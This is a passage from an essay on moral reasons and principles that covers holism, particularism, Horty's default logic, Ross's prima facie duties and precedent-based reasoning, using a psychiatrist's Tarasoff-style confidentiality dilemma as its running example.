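An atomist can reply by including more of the context in the reason. Perhaps my full reason for returning the book was that I borrowed it from its rightful owner, and that always counts in favor of returning it. Roger Crisp, Brad Hooker and Joseph Raz have proposed views of this kind. One worry is that if reasons are large collections of facts, the same reason will rarely occur twice. It also becomes doubtful that people act for reasons, since few people have the whole collection in mind. This worry has less force in the book example, where the original reason needs only a small addition.

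The atomist can also say that borrowing is a derivative reason, which matters only because owners have a claim to their property. This is harder to say about pleasure, which seems as fundamental as any reason. Particularists give the example of Tyler, who tortures a cat for fun. They think his pleasure counts against what he does, whereas a utilitarian thinks it counts in favour but is outweighed by the cat's pain. We can separate the two views by supposing that the cat is really a lifelike toy, which feels no pain, though Tyler doesn't know this. If his pleasure counts as it normally does, then the more he enjoys himself, the better. Anyone who thinks his enjoyment makes things worse has a reason to be a holist about pleasure.

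### From holism to particularism

Dancy goes further and defends particularism, usually understood as the view that no finite set of exceptionless principles could account for every moral truth. Ross doubted that there were such principles for duty proper, but he relied on them for pro tanto duties. Dancy rejects them for both. His main argument is that if context determines whether a fact counts, we can't say in advance that it does.

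The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that a promise is a reason to do what one promised unless the promise was coerced or the person it was made to has released one from it, and that there are no other exceptions. Then, as holists say, the fact that one promised counts in some situations and not in others, but a short principle covers all of them. Pekka Väyrynen has made this point against Dancy, as have Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge. McKeever and Ridge add that Kant was arguably a holist in this sense. He seems to have thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act if it is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing.

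Dancy answered that even if holism is consistent with principles, it would make them "cosmic accidents", because nothing in the nature of reasons would explain why they followed a pattern. But something else might. If being good simply *is* being a pleasure that isn't malicious, then it is no accident that pleasure is good except when malicious.

Defenders of moral principles can't refute their opponents just by pointing out that some moral generalisations are true. Almost everyone agrees that two situations can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. So a gigantic list could in theory describe every possible situation and give the correct verdict for each. Both sides agree that this list isn't a principle, because it is full of irrelevant details and explains nothing.

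McKeever and Ridge offer a better argument. A wise person can make reliable moral judgments in situations that are new to her, and they think this is possible only if there is a limited number of considerations, and a limited number of facts that enable or disable them in regular ways. She needn't be able to state the principles, just as a native speaker can see that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. Schroeder objects that McKeever and Ridge assume too much about how reliable wise people are, and others think moral skill can cover a wide range of cases but fail in utterly novel ones. Such failures would suggest that people rely on a limited stock of patterns, but would leave open whether morality itself contains anything more.

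### Whether particularists can say what a reason is

Besides holism, particularists usually claim that no finite formula turns the reasons in a situation into a verdict. Berker (2007) argues in *Particular Reasons* that someone who accepts both claims can no longer explain what a reason is.

He begins with the comparison between reasons and forces. Suppose no formula describes how the force one particle exerts on another depends on the positions of all the other particles, or how the separate forces combine. It would then be unclear what we meant by saying that one particle pulls another to the left. We couldn't mean that the second particle would move left if nothing else were acting on it, because the force might be different if the other particles were gone. We also couldn't mean that the pull contributes something leftward to the total.

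Berker thinks reasons face the same problem. If we define a reason for an act as a fact that would make the act right if nothing else were relevant, then holism is false, because a fact that passes this test passes it in every situation. Dancy rejects another option, which is to say that taking a reason away makes the act less right. He argues that friendship may be a reason to do something for a friend, even though doing the same thing for someone who isn't a friend would be better still.

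Particularists prefer to say that a reason counts towards an act's being right, or simply counts in favour of the act. Berker answers that this makes sense only if adding a reason for the act always strengthens the overall case for it, and adding a reason against it always weakens the case. Many formulas for combining reasons don't work like that. Suppose we give reasons for the act positive scores and reasons against it negative ones. If we square the first score before adding the second, a reason against with a score of −3 adds 9 to the case for the act. If we multiply the scores, two reasons against, scoring −3 and −4, produce a total of 12 in its favour. Particularists say that nobody could write down the correct formula, so it is unclear how they could know that it isn't like one of these.

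Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, replies that a method of combining reasons can meet Berker's condition even if nobody can write it down. Perhaps we should sometimes add the weights, and at other times double the weights of the reasons against before adding, with no finite rule for when to do which. Reasons against an act weaken the case for it on either method. Berker had shown that some patchworks of this sort fail. For instance, if we subtract 500 from the total whenever the first reason has a weight of exactly 10, a reason for the act can reduce the total by 490. But Lechler points out that only some patchworks have this problem. She also thinks a particularist may trust that the condition holds because it has held in every case considered so far.

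Dancy says that adding a second reason for an act may weaken the case for it. Lechler explains how this could be true with an example about choosing a bar. One bar has live music, but the musicians are bad. We then learn that they play folk music, which we don't much like. That is a further reason not to go, but bad playing bothers us less in folk music. Suppose the bad playing originally weighs 20 against going, and the folk music adds 5 but reduces the weight of the bad playing to 10. The total against going falls from 20 to 15 because the folk music's indirect effect as a modifier is larger than its direct effect as a reason.

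This shows that the particularist's position is coherent, but not that it is true. If past cases entitle us to believe that reasons against an act always weaken the case for it, we already know one exceptionless truth about how reasons combine. Berker asks why we couldn't discover more such truths, until we knew enough to state the formula. He suggests that particularists might do better to stop talking about separate reasons and say that only whole situations determine what is right. But they could then no longer use the argument from holism, which is about separate reasons.

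### Principles that hold other things equal

Particularists also have to explain why some facts seem more important than others. If any fact could be a reason in suitable circumstances, the colour of someone's shoelaces is in principle no different from a promise. Dancy answers that some facts are reasons by default. Pain is bad by default, for example, so only cases where it isn't bad need further explanation. McKeever and Ridge argue in *Turning on Default Reasons* that most ways of drawing this distinction are either implausible or too weak to solve the problem. They think the particularist's mistake is to allow so many kinds of fact to be reasons.

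A less radical view is that moral principles exist but hold only other things being equal. Paul Pietroski develops this idea in *Prima Facie Obligations, Ceteris Paribus Laws in Moral Theory* (1993). "Ceteris paribus" is Latin for "other things being equal", and many scientific generalisations seem to need such a clause. For example, a fall in supply raises prices, other things being equal, and a case where prices stay level because demand also fell doesn't refute this. Similarly, someone who makes a promise has a pro tanto duty to keep it, so he ought to keep it, other things being equal.

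One objection to such principles is that they are empty. "Keep your promises unless the duty to keep them is overridden" may seem to mean only "keep your promises, except when you needn't", which no case could count against. In later work on scientific laws, Pietroski and Georges Rey answered a similar objection by requiring each exception to have an independent explanation, one that also explains other facts. The victims' injuries meet this condition because they explain both why the traveller may miss his appointment and why a passer-by with no appointment should stop. An exception for promises on Tuesdays would not meet it if Tuesdays made no other moral difference.

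Even when other considerations outweigh the promise, Ross's reading of the principle implies that the traveller still owes his friend something.

Richard Holton suggests that moral principles contain a hidden clause, "and that's it". For example, if an act is a lie *and that's it*, it is wrong. The clause means that, given the facts, no other principle supersedes this one. If lying would save a life, a further principle applies, and another may supersede that one. Holton can therefore say that each moral truth has a principle that explains it, while agreeing with particularists that no finite set of principles explains them all.

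Mark Lance and Margaret Little allow a wider range of exceptions. They think lying is wrong in privileged or normal conditions. Conditions can fail to be privileged because a murderer is at the door, but also because we are playing a game in which deceiving each other is part of the fun. In the game, the rule against lying has no point, and no other principle supersedes it. This fits the distinction between outweighing and disabling. But we need a way to tell which conditions are privileged. If they are just the conditions in which lying is wrong, the principle is empty again. Tsu (2009), in *How the Ceteris Paribus Principles of Morality Lie*, argues that principles understood in Lance and Little's way can't plausibly be called true.

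Väyrynen's *hedged* principles are meant to avoid this problem by referring to whatever makes the feature matter. Suppose that promises matter because they give people an assurance they are entitled to rely on. Under a hedged principle, a promise then counts when it gives such an assurance. Someone who gets a promise by making a threat isn't entitled to rely on it, so the same idea explains both the rule and the exception. The principle is only as good as the explanation behind it, and philosophers disagree about why promises bind. But we can argue about that explanation without already knowing the verdict in every case.

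Ravi Thakral compares moral principles with generic sentences such as "tigers have stripes", which is true even though some albino tigers have none. Generics differ greatly in how many exceptions they allow. "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true though few of them do, while "bishops move diagonally" has no exceptions, and Thakral thinks a principle against torturing babies for fun may have none either. The comparison explains how people can accept "lying is wrong" while knowing of many permissible lies. But a generic can be true whether its exceptions are rare or common, so someone who knows only that lying is wrong can't tell how confident to be that the next lie is wrong.

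### Horty's default logic

In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If "he promised" and "whoever promises ought to keep the promise" imply that the traveller ought to meet his friend, they still imply it once we add that there has been an accident. But when we reason with principles that have exceptions, we draw conclusions that we may withdraw if we learn more.

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, is designed for reasoning of this kind. John Horty used it to build a theory of reasons in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), and Horty (2012) developed the theory in a book with the same title. The theory starts with some facts, some default rules and an order of priority among the rules. In Ross's case, the facts are that the traveller promised to meet his friend, that someone has been hurt in an accident, and that he can't both keep the appointment and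 help. There are two default rules:

- **D1:** if he promised to meet his friend, he is to meet him.
- **D2:** if someone is hurt, he is to help.

D2 has priority over D1. Horty calls a set of rules a *scenario*, and we now look for one that the traveller can consistently follow. The four scenarios are neither rule, D1 alone, D2 alone, and both. We test a scenario by assuming the facts and the conclusions of its rules, then checking the status of every rule, including those outside it.

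1. A rule is *triggered* if the facts and those conclusions imply its "if" clause. The traveller did promise and someone is hurt, so both rules are triggered in every scenario.
2. A rule is *conflicted* if the facts and those conclusions rule out what it recommends. If the scenario contains D2, he is helping, so he can't meet his friend, and D1 is conflicted.
3. A rule is *defeated* if a triggered rule with higher priority recommends something incompatible with it. D1 is defeated in every scenario, because D2 is always triggered and has priority.

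A rule is *binding* if it is triggered and is neither conflicted nor defeated. The scenario is acceptable if it contains all the binding rules and no others. (Horty adds a condition to stop rules from supporting one another in a circle, which makes no difference here.)

| Scenario | Binding rules | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | D2 | No, because it leaves out D2 |
| D1 alone | None | No, because D1 is defeated |
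| D2 alone | D2 | Yes |
| Both rules | None | No, because he can't do both |

Only the third scenario passes, so the traveller ought to help. In the second, D2 isn't binding, because a man who is meeting his friend can't also help. But D2 is still triggered and still defeats D1, so he can't escape the duty to help by planning to keep his appointment.

Horty says that a fact is a reason when it triggers a default rule. The promise triggers D1 even though D2 defeats D1, so the promise is still a reason. This is Ross's distinction between a pro tanto duty and duty proper. Horty's theory draws the distinction without numbers, because it only ranks the rules in order of priority.

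### Adding a threat

Suppose now that the friend got the promise by threatening the traveller. We add this to the facts, along with a third rule:

- **D3:** if the promise was coerced, D1 is out of play.

Horty changes the definition of "triggered" so that a rule that is out of play can't be triggered, even if its "if" clause is true. Suppose first that there is no accident. A scenario containing D1 alone fails, because D3 is triggered and nothing opposes it, so D3 is binding and should be included. A scenario containing both D1 and D3 also fails, because D3 puts D1 out of play, so D1 is no longer binding. Only the scenario containing D3 alone passes. As should be the case with a coerced promise, the traveller has no duty to meet his friend but may still go, since no rule requires him to stay away.

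If there is also an accident, the only acceptable scenario contains D2 and D3. The traveller ought to help, as in Ross's original case, but the logic distinguishes the two cases because the promise is no longer triggered and so isn't a reason.

We can also make exceptions to exceptions. Suppose the traveller freely repeats the promise a week later, when the threat is over. A fourth rule could put D3 out of play, so that D1 would be triggered again. (It might be more natural to treat the repetition as a new promise with its own default rule, and the logic allows that too.)

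Horty uses the same device for Raz's exclusionary reasons, but it seems less accurate there. Kelly's undertaking about the hospital rota was supposed to leave her promise to Dave at full weight. If the undertaking stopped the default rule about promises from being triggered, her promise wouldn't be a reason at all. To represent Raz's view, we would need a way to stop a rule from affecting the decision while leaving it triggered.

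### General rules for variable reasons

The coerced promise also bears on Dancy's argument. The traveller's promise is a reason in the first case but not in the second, as holism says. Yet the same three general rules gave both results once we supplied the facts. Horty concludes that holism is compatible with general principles and doesn't lead to extreme particularism.

With this approach, we don't have to write every exception, such as "unless coerced or released", into D1. D1 can stay as it is while other rules determine when it applies, though someone still has to supply those rules.

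A reversal like the one in the drug example needs three rules. The first says that if a thing looks red, we should conclude it is red. The second sets the first aside if we have taken the drug. The third says that if a thing looks red and we have taken the drug, we should conclude it is blue. This gives the right answer, but the reason to believe the thing is blue is now a combination of two facts. Dancy would say that the reason is just how the thing looks, and that the drug is part of the background. An atomist who includes the background in the reason would accept Horty's version.

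A particularist can accept everything Horty proves and still deny that any finite list of default rules is enough. Perhaps coercion disables most but not all promises, and the exceptions have their own exceptions, without end. Horty's logic doesn't rule this out, but it does mean that a particularist needs an argument for the endless list that goes beyond holism.

### When neither rule has priority

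If rules D1 and D2 conflict but neither has priority, neither defeats the other. The scenario containing only D1 passes the test, because D1 is binding and D2 is conflicted. The scenario containing only D2 also passes, with the roles reversed. The lifeguard who can save only one of two twins is in this position, with one acceptable scenario for each twin.

There are two ways to work out what she ought to do. On the first, she ought to do whatever follows from *at least one* acceptable scenario. So she ought to save the first twin and she ought to save the second, but it isn't true that she ought to save both, because no acceptable scenario contains both rules. On the second, she ought to do only what follows from *every* acceptable scenario. So she ought to save one twin or the other, but there is no particular twin she ought to save.

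The first reading requires giving up the agglomeration principle, as Williams and van Fraassen did, and the second matches what opponents of dilemmas usually say. The logic works with either, so accepting both oughts need not lead to a formal contradiction. But the first reading makes saving the first twin both required and forbidden, since saving the second means not saving the first. Someone who finds that impossible to believe will choose the second reading.

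Both readings treat all unranked rules alike. The twins' claims are presumably equal, whereas the claims on Sartre's student may not be precisely comparable. Horty's order can represent this difference, because it can rank a slightly stronger reason for the student to stay above his original reason to stay, without ranking either against his reason to fight. But when the student chooses between his original two duties, the result is the same as for the twins.

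### Two weights as rules of inference

Default logic uses a single order of priority, so it can't represent Tucker's view that a reason has both justifying and requiring weight. In *Toward a Principle-Based Analysis of Dual-Scale Detachment*, De Wit, Knoks and van der Torre turn his model into rules of inference for detachment, the step from a set of reasons to a conclusion about what is permissible or required. In their example, you must choose between saving your partner and saving two strangers. Saving your partner seems permissible even though every life is equally valuable. On Tucker's model, the reasons to save your partner have enough justifying weight to make it permissible, but not enough requiring weight to make it required.

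De Wit and colleagues compare the dual-scale system with a single-scale system and two simpler ones by checking which of eleven general principles each satisfies. The single-scale system satisfies three that the dual-scale system doesn't, including NoDilemmas.

Two scales could produce a dilemma. Suppose you have two options, and the reasons for each have a justifying weight of 5 and a requiring weight of 10. An option is permissible only if its justifying weight is at least as great as the requiring weight for the alternative. Since 5 is less than 10, neither option is permissible. This can't happen with a single weight, because the heavier option is permissible, and if the two are equal, both are.

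A defender of two weights can avoid the result by assuming that no option has more requiring than justifying weight. The option with the greater requiring weight, or either option if they are equal, is then permissible, because its justifying weight is at least as great as its own requiring weight and therefore at least as great as the other option's. The burns in the rescue case satisfy this assumption, since they justify far more than they require. But the assumption is a substantive moral claim, and someone who believes in genuine dilemmas could reject it and use two weights to describe Sophie's choice.

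### Where the priorities come from

In the accident case, we simply stated that D2 had priority over D1. It followed that the traveller should help, but anyone who accepted the priority already knew that. If we had reversed the order, the same steps would have led to the conclusion that the traveller should drive past the victims.

Horty partly answers this by allowing default rules to set priorities. One rule might give helping priority over keeping an appointment if the injury is serious, and another might reverse that order if the injury is only a scratch and the appointment is a wedding. The order then depends on the facts of the case, as it should. But these rules can also conflict. If the injury is moderately serious and the traveller is the best man, we need to know which priority rule has priority. We can add a rule for that, but at some point we have to accept a ranking that no further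 rule supports, and Ross would say that we must use judgment to decide it.

The order of priority also doesn't determine how reasons combine. In the case of the sprained ankle, suppose that helping has priority over the promise, the favour and the past wrong. The rule for helping then defeats each of them separately, so their number makes no difference. To conclude that he should drive on, we have to add a rule that applies when all three are present and give it priority over helping. The logic can use that rule, but we must first decide that the three together outweigh helping. Formal systems with numerical weights can add the weights instead, but someone has to supply them.

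Priorities may come from earlier decisions. If we are confident that a past traveller was right to miss an appointment to help someone, we can conclude that helping outranked keeping the appointment in that case. We still have to decide whether a new case is similar enough for the ranking to apply.

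## Reaching a verdict without a complete theory

Suppose a patient tells his psychiatrist that he is going to kill his former girlfriend. The psychiatrist has a duty to keep what he says confidential, but she could probably save the woman's life by revealing it. She has to decide today, although nobody can give her a complete list of the relevant considerations, their exact weights and the rule for combining them.

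### What Ross thought we can know

In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the chapter of *The Right and the Good* that introduces prima facie duties, Ross says that we know the general principles with certainty. He thought it self-evident, like an axiom of mathematics, that having promised to do something counts in favour of doing it. But he allowed that it takes time to see this. Children find that two matches and two matches make four, then that the same is true of balls on a wire, and eventually see that it must be true of any two things and any other two. Ross thought that we similarly begin with particular promises and come to see that the principle holds for all of them.

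Ross thought our verdict on a particular act, by contrast, is only a "considered opinion". If one feature of the act counts for it and another counts against it, the verdict isn't self-evident. Nor can we deduce it from the principles, because they specify which considerations count, but not which outweigh the others in a particular case. Almost any act will also help or harm people in ways that nobody foresees. The psychiatrist therefore takes what Ross calls a moral risk, whatever she does.

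Ross believed there is a right answer that the psychiatrist may miss. If the patient would never have hurt anyone, it may have been right to keep quiet. In that case, warning the woman was a mistake, though nobody should blame the psychiatrist for it. Ross saw much truth in calling the right act a fortunate one, but he didn't think this made deliberation pointless. We never know for certain what will be to our own advantage either, but we still do better by estimating it than by acting on a whim.

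### The argument for a supreme principle

The argument for a single supreme principle, which Mill called an "umpire", rests on Sidgwick's assumption that only a more general and more firmly justified principle can settle a conflict between two others. If that principle can conflict with another, we need a further principle to settle that conflict. This can't go on forever, so if we can rationally settle every moral conflict, there must be one principle that settles them all.

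Even if the argument works, it may not help the psychiatrist much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill conceded that people generally can't do the calculations his principle of utility requires. He thought they could rely on secondary principles that humanity has learned from experience. "Keep your patients' secrets" and "warn people who are in danger" are presumably two of these, and here they conflict. To settle the conflict by utility, she would have to estimate how many future patients would stop confiding in their doctors, and what they would then do.

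Rawls rejected Sidgwick's assumption because he thought particular judgments can also correct principles. Suppose the psychiatrist starts with the principle that she must never repeat what a patient tells her. If she is sure that she should warn the woman, she can revise the principle. Another time, she may feel it would be fine to tell a patient's employer about his drinking. If she then sees that this conflicts with a principle that fits nearly everything else she believes about confidentiality, she can give up the judgment. Rawls called the result of such adjustments reflective equilibrium.

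Ross's method was closer to this than his talk of axioms suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treated the moral convictions of thoughtful people as data, and would reject one only if it conflicted with others that stood up better to reflection. Unlike Sidgwick, who wanted moral philosophy to correct common sense and make it systematic, Ross would not give up a conviction merely to make a theory neater.

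A follower of Sidgwick can object that prejudices may fit together well, and that two people who start from different convictions may never agree. This is a serious problem for Rawls, but appealing to a supreme principle doesn't avoid it, since people also disagree about which principle is supreme. Sidgwick himself argued for utilitarianism partly by showing how much of common-sense morality it could explain. If our ordinary judgments can support a general principle, it is hard to see why they could never count against one.

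### Whether Ross left us with a heap of duties

In 1931 H. W. B. Joseph objected that views like Ross's treat our obligations as an unrelated heap. David McNaughton replied in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* (1996) that Ross's short list of basic duties explains a much longer list of ordinary ones. Lying, for instance, is normally wrong because it injures someone and breaks an implicit promise to say what one thinks. We can also use this explanation to see when the duty is weaker. A habitual liar has shown that he doesn't accept that implicit agreement, so other people are less strictly bound to tell him the truth. In a game that requires lying, there is no such promise and arguably no injury, so nothing counts against lying.

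We can explain the psychiatrist's duty of confidentiality in the same way. It seems to rest on an implicit promise, on the harm that gossip would do to the patient, and on the benefits of a system in which people with violent thoughts feel able to ask for help. If she told the patient at their first meeting that she would report any threats, she never promised to keep this threat secret. Her duty is then weaker, though the other two grounds remain.

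McNaughton points out that Euclid's geometry has five axioms, and nobody takes that as a reason to deny that it is a system. This is a good reply to the charge that Ross's list is arbitrary. However, Euclid's axioms never conflict, and Ross's duties do, so the comparison doesn't help with the complaint that Ross gives no guidance about conflicts.

McNaughton examines Ross's remark that beneficence defeats a promise only when the good is very great and the promise "comparatively trivial". This may mean only that the promise must be trivial compared with the good at stake, or it may mean that the promise must be trivial compared with other promises. On the second reading, no amount of good could justify breaking a sufficiently solemn promise. McNaughton doesn't find this attractive for promises, but he thinks it may be true that no amount of good could justify killing an innocent child. If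 so, a system of prima facie duties has room for something like an absolute prohibition. Neither reading settles the psychiatrist's case, because a life is a very great good and a promise of medical confidentiality is not trivial.

### Making the duties more specific

Henry Richardson proposed another way to deal with conflicts in *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990). Instead of asking which duty is weightier, we make the duties more precise until we can see what they require in the case at hand. We do this by adding clauses about who must do what, to whom, when, how and why. The psychiatrist starts with two duties:

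- Keep secret what your patients tell you.
- Protect people from serious harm.

After thinking about what each is for, she might replace them with these:

- Keep secret what your patients tell you, unless it is a serious plan to injure someone.
- If a patient seriously threatens someone, protect that person by telling her or the police what they need to know.

The conflict is gone, and she hasn't had to say that one duty outweighed the other. Richardson's method is supposed to differ from inventing a convenient exception because it sets two requirements. The added clauses must be relevant to the original duty, and the new set of duties must fit better with everything else she accepts on reflection. A clause excluding patients who are behind with their fees would fail this test.

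But she could also have narrowed the second duty, so that it required her to protect people only by means that don't break a confidence. That would remove the conflict too, and she would have to stay silent. Richardson would ask which version fits better with her other convictions. If she thinks doctors should report gunshot wounds and some infectious diseases, the version that lets her speak probably fits better. Someone who also rejected those duties to report could have an equally coherent view on which she must keep quiet. Most of us would say this view is worse because a life matters more than a secret, and that judgment looks like weighing.

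Specification makes it harder to explain what the doctor owes the patient afterwards, just as writing an exception for blizzards into the cabin owner's rights makes it harder to explain what the owner is owed. A defender of specification could reply that doctors have a separate duty to be open with their patients.

### Balancing under stated conditions

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* first appeared in 1979, use specification but think that doctors often have to balance duties too. To make balancing less dependent on bare intuition, later editions of the book give six conditions for infringing one duty in order to fulfil another. Here is how they might apply to warning the woman:

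1. *There are good reasons to act on the overriding duty.* Her life is in danger, and the threat seems real.
2. *The infringement has a realistic chance of achieving its aim.* If she knows about the threat, she can stay somewhere else.
3. *No morally preferable alternative is available.* If the patient would agree to enter hospital today, the psychiatrist should try that first.
4. *The infringement is as slight as possible.* The woman needs to hear about the threat but not about the patient's childhood.
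5. *The person infringing the duty minimises any bad effects.* The psychiatrist might tell the patient what she is doing and offer to go on treating him.
6. *She treats everyone affected impartially.* She would do the same if she liked this patient better.

These conditions rule out many actions, such as telephoning the patient's employer. They also apply if the psychiatrist decides to keep the secret. She then infringes her duty to protect the woman, so she should keep it in the way that leaves the woman in least danger. But the first condition leaves the main question, whether to reveal the secret, to her judgment. Someone who thought medical secrets sacred could accept all six conditions and still say that nobody ever has a good enough reason to reveal one.

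### Comparing the case with settled ones

The psychiatrist might be more certain about a case that a court has already decided. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but soon released him. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim.

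People who accept this decision for different reasons can still use it as a starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin's suggestion that the more people disagree about moral theories, the more they may have to rely on the cases they agree about. But a new case may resemble several old ones. Surrogate motherhood, for example, involves paying someone for child care, as babysitting does, and paying for the intimate use of someone's body, as prostitution does. The Encyclopedia admits there is little useful to say about how to choose between such analogies. Kagan's warning that a factor may matter in one pair of cases and not in another applies here too.

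John Horty has worked out an exact account of one part of this reasoning. He connected it with his default logic in a 2016 paper, and Horty (2025) develops it at book length. He thinks people reason from precedent all the time outside the law. In the book's introduction, two parents, Jo and Jack, have agreed to respect each other's decisions about their children. One night Jo lets Emma stay up to watch television because she is nine. The next day Max, who is twelve, asks to stay up too, and Jack refuses because Max hasn't done his homework. Max can't complain that Jack has ignored the precedent, because Emma had done hers.

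In Horty's account, each case consists of the factors that favour one outcome, the factors that favour the other, and the decision. Suppose a hospital committee has considered one case like the psychiatrist's, in which the patient made a serious *threat* against a clear *target* and spoke in *confidence*. The committee decided to tell the target. In the simplest version of the account, a new case must go the same way if it supports telling at least as strongly, meaning that it includes every factor that favoured telling in the old case and no factor against telling that the old case lacked.

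| New case | Factors for telling | Factors against | Does the old case settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient has also hurt someone before | threat, target, past violence | confidence | Yes, tell |
| He agrees to enter hospital today | threat, target | confidence, hospital | No |
| He won't say whom he means to attack | threat | confidence | No |

The committee can decide the case in the top row without giving any factor a number. It only needs to assume that past violence doesn't weaken the case for telling. A holist about reasons will say that even this could be false in some circumstances, though it is hard to think of any.

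If a patient who has made a serious threat against a clear target agrees to enter hospital, the committee may either disclose the threat or keep quiet. If it keeps quiet because he agreed, it has decided that his going into hospital outweighs the threat, and it must keep quiet in the next case with the same factors. If the next patient also has a history of violence, the committee may again decide either way.

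The case with no clear target depends on which version of the account we use. What Horty calls the *reason model* also takes into account the reason the committee gave. If the committee said it was telling the target because the patient had made a serious threat, it ranked a serious threat above confidentiality. Anyone who now kept quiet merely to protect confidentiality would reverse that ranking, so the reason model requires them to tell someone, perhaps the police. If the committee's stated reason was a threat *and* a clear target, the new case remains open.

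A committee that dislikes this result might claim that the clear target was always an essential part of the earlier reason. Judges sometimes make the same kind of claim. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, proves that if judges may do this without limit, the reasons they state no longer constrain anyone, and only the facts and outcomes of past cases matter. Mullins would treat the practice as a restricted way of overruling a precedent. The committee could instead say that the lack of a clear target is a new factor against telling, but Mullins warns that this move isn't always available. For example, if a company bribed a rival's employee to learn a trade secret, that counts against the company, but the fact that it bribed nobody doesn't count in its favour.

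Precedents can also conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example where one past case requires a decision for the plaintiff and another requires a decision for the defendant. The psychiatrist would face such a conflict if her committee had once kept quiet about a violent patient who threatened a clear target, because its other decision requires her to tell.

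Where precedents leave a case open, judges have to decide which factors matter more. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) lists some of the arguments they use, including that life is more important than property, that a decision would lead to a flood of lawsuits, and that another area of law has already settled a similar point. Justice William Clark's dissent in *Tarasoff* relied on likely consequences. He argued that if therapists had to warn potential victims, patients would stop confiding in them and violence would increase.

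A past decision may have been wrong, so it isn't obvious why it should bind anyone's conscience. Horty offers an answer for communities in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), where he argues that courts build up a shared ranking of reasons case by case. He thinks this is a sensible way to combine the values of different people when their decisions affect everyone. That gives a hospital committee a good reason to follow its precedents, since patients should be able to know what to expect. A psychiatrist deciding alone may treat the same precedents only as evidence of what thoughtful people concluded.

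### When ranges of weights are enough

People are often unable to give a consideration an exact weight but are willing to say that it lies between certain limits. Suppose the psychiatrist thinks that the considerations in her case can be added, and gives them these ranges:

| Consideration | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the woman (for telling) | 60 | 100 |
| Keeping the patient's confidence (against) | 20 | 30 |
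| Harm to the patient (against) | 5 | 15 |
| Other patients' trust (against) | 5 | 10 |

The case for telling is weakest when protecting the woman has its lowest weight and the considerations against telling have their highest. Even then, telling comes out ahead by 60 − (30 + 15 + 10) = 5. Every other combination raises a weight in favour of telling or lowers a weight against it, so she can be confident in the verdict without knowing any of the weights exactly.

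Amartya Sen made a similar point about comparing people's welfare in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). We can say that the Romans were worse off overall when Rome burned, even if Nero enjoyed it. We don't need to know exactly how to compare his pleasure with their suffering, because no reasonable comparison would make his pleasure greater.

Now suppose the patient's threat was vaguer, so that protecting the woman might weigh anything from 30 to 100. The balance could then be anywhere from 25 against telling to 70 in favour. These ranges don't settle what to do, but they do show what information would help. Knowing exactly how much other patients' trust matters wouldn't settle it, because the balance could still fall on either side of zero. But if a colleague's assessment of the danger convinced her that protecting the woman weighs more than 55, the balance would favour telling.

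Comparing only the total ranges for each option can hide which one is better. Suppose that telling the woman alone would protect her to the value of 80, and that telling the police as well would raise this to 95 but add a drawback of 5. Breaking the patient's confidence also counts against any disclosure, by an uncertain amount between 20 and 40. Telling the woman alone is then worth between 40 and 60, and telling both is worth between 50 and 70. These ranges overlap, but the uncertain amount is the same in both options, so telling both is better by 10 whatever that amount is.

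The method is less reliable when the considerations affect one another's weight. The weakest case for telling may then lie in the middle of the ranges, where checking only the ends would miss it. The ranges may also be too narrow. If a colleague thinks the patient's confidence could weigh as much as 40, the worst result in the original case is 60 − 65, or 5 against telling, and the two of them can no longer settle the case by showing that every weighting favours telling. Someone who thinks that nothing could outweigh a medical secret won't accept any upper limit on its weight.

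### Whether people's compromises are consistent

People can't use weights to reach a verdict, even roughly, if their judgments about trade-offs contradict each other. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, tested for such contradictions with a dilemma about a war. Country A is certain to defeat country B. If A fights only the opposing army, millions of soldiers will die. If A also bombs civilians, B will surrender sooner and fewer soldiers will die. Participants could choose to sacrifice none, all or, in most cases, some of the civilians at risk.

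The 1,745 participants, all adults in the United States, each judged two versions of 21 scenarios in which the number of soldiers saved for each civilian killed varied from 1.17 to 7. In one version, the soldiers were conscripts and the civilians had opposed the war. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Six scenarios offered only the two extremes. The other fifteen also offered compromises, and 71 per cent of participants chose one at least once. Those participants compromised 58 per cent of the time when they could.

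As an example of inconsistency, suppose someone can either spare 1 million civilians and save 3 million soldiers, or spare no civilians and save 6 million soldiers. If she chooses the first option, she must also prefer it to sparing no civilians and saving only 5 million soldiers. Now suppose she can either spare no civilians and save 5 million soldiers, or spare 1 million civilians and save 4 million soldiers. If she spares no civilians this time, she contradicts herself, because the option she rejects spares as many civilians as her first choice did and saves more soldiers.

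A person could contradict herself in this way up to 152 times across the 21 scenarios. Simulated participants who answered at random had a median of 61 contradictions. Between 71 and 78 per cent of the real participants, depending on the version, never contradicted themselves. Among those who compromised, 58 to 64 per cent had no contradictions, and about 90 per cent had no more than seven. People also changed their judgments in a sensible direction between versions. On a scale where 0.5 means civilians and soldiers count equally, the weight given to civilians was 0.61 when neither group was willing, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war.

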